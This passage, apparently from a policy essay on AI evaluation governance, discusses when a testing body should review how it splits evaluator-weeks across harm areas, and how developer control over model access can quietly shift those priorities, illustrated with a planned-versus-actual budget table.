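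- a developer grants or withdraws important access
- an appeal brings new evidence or a strong argument about the weights.

A burst of news coverage shouldn't be enough by itself to trigger a review of the priorities. The staff should first check whether the coverage contains new facts, and leave any change in public values to the next panel. Reviews also use up evaluation effort. If each took two evaluator-weeks, monthly reviews would use 24 of the body's 100 evaluator-weeks a year.

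### When developers control access

A developer can influence the division without ever discussing priorities. It may welcome cyber tests that help it fix weaknesses, but resist a bias test that could support a lawsuit. Suppose the testing body's year goes like this:

| Harm area | Planned weeks | Actual weeks | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 25 | 12 | A developer withheld records of past decisions |
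| Misinformation | 25 | 23 | Too few volunteers signed up |
| Cyber misuse | 30 | 45 | Access was easy, so the spare weeks went here |
| Loss of control | 20 | 20 | None |

Nobody decided that cyber misuse deserved nearly half the budget. If the staff base next year's plan on the actual figures, the developer's refusal will influence the body's priorities.

Staff may also adjust their plans before any developer refuses a test. A team that needs early access to the next model has a reason to avoid proposing tests the developer would dislike, and a comparison of planned and actual weeks would not show this. A legal right to access would reduce the problem. Without one, the body can publish its plan before it negotiates, and set aside some weeks for work that needs no developer's permission, such as testing products anyone can buy or models anyone can download. It can also decide in advance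 where spare weeks will go, so that they don't automatically go to whichever harm developers are most willing to let it test for.
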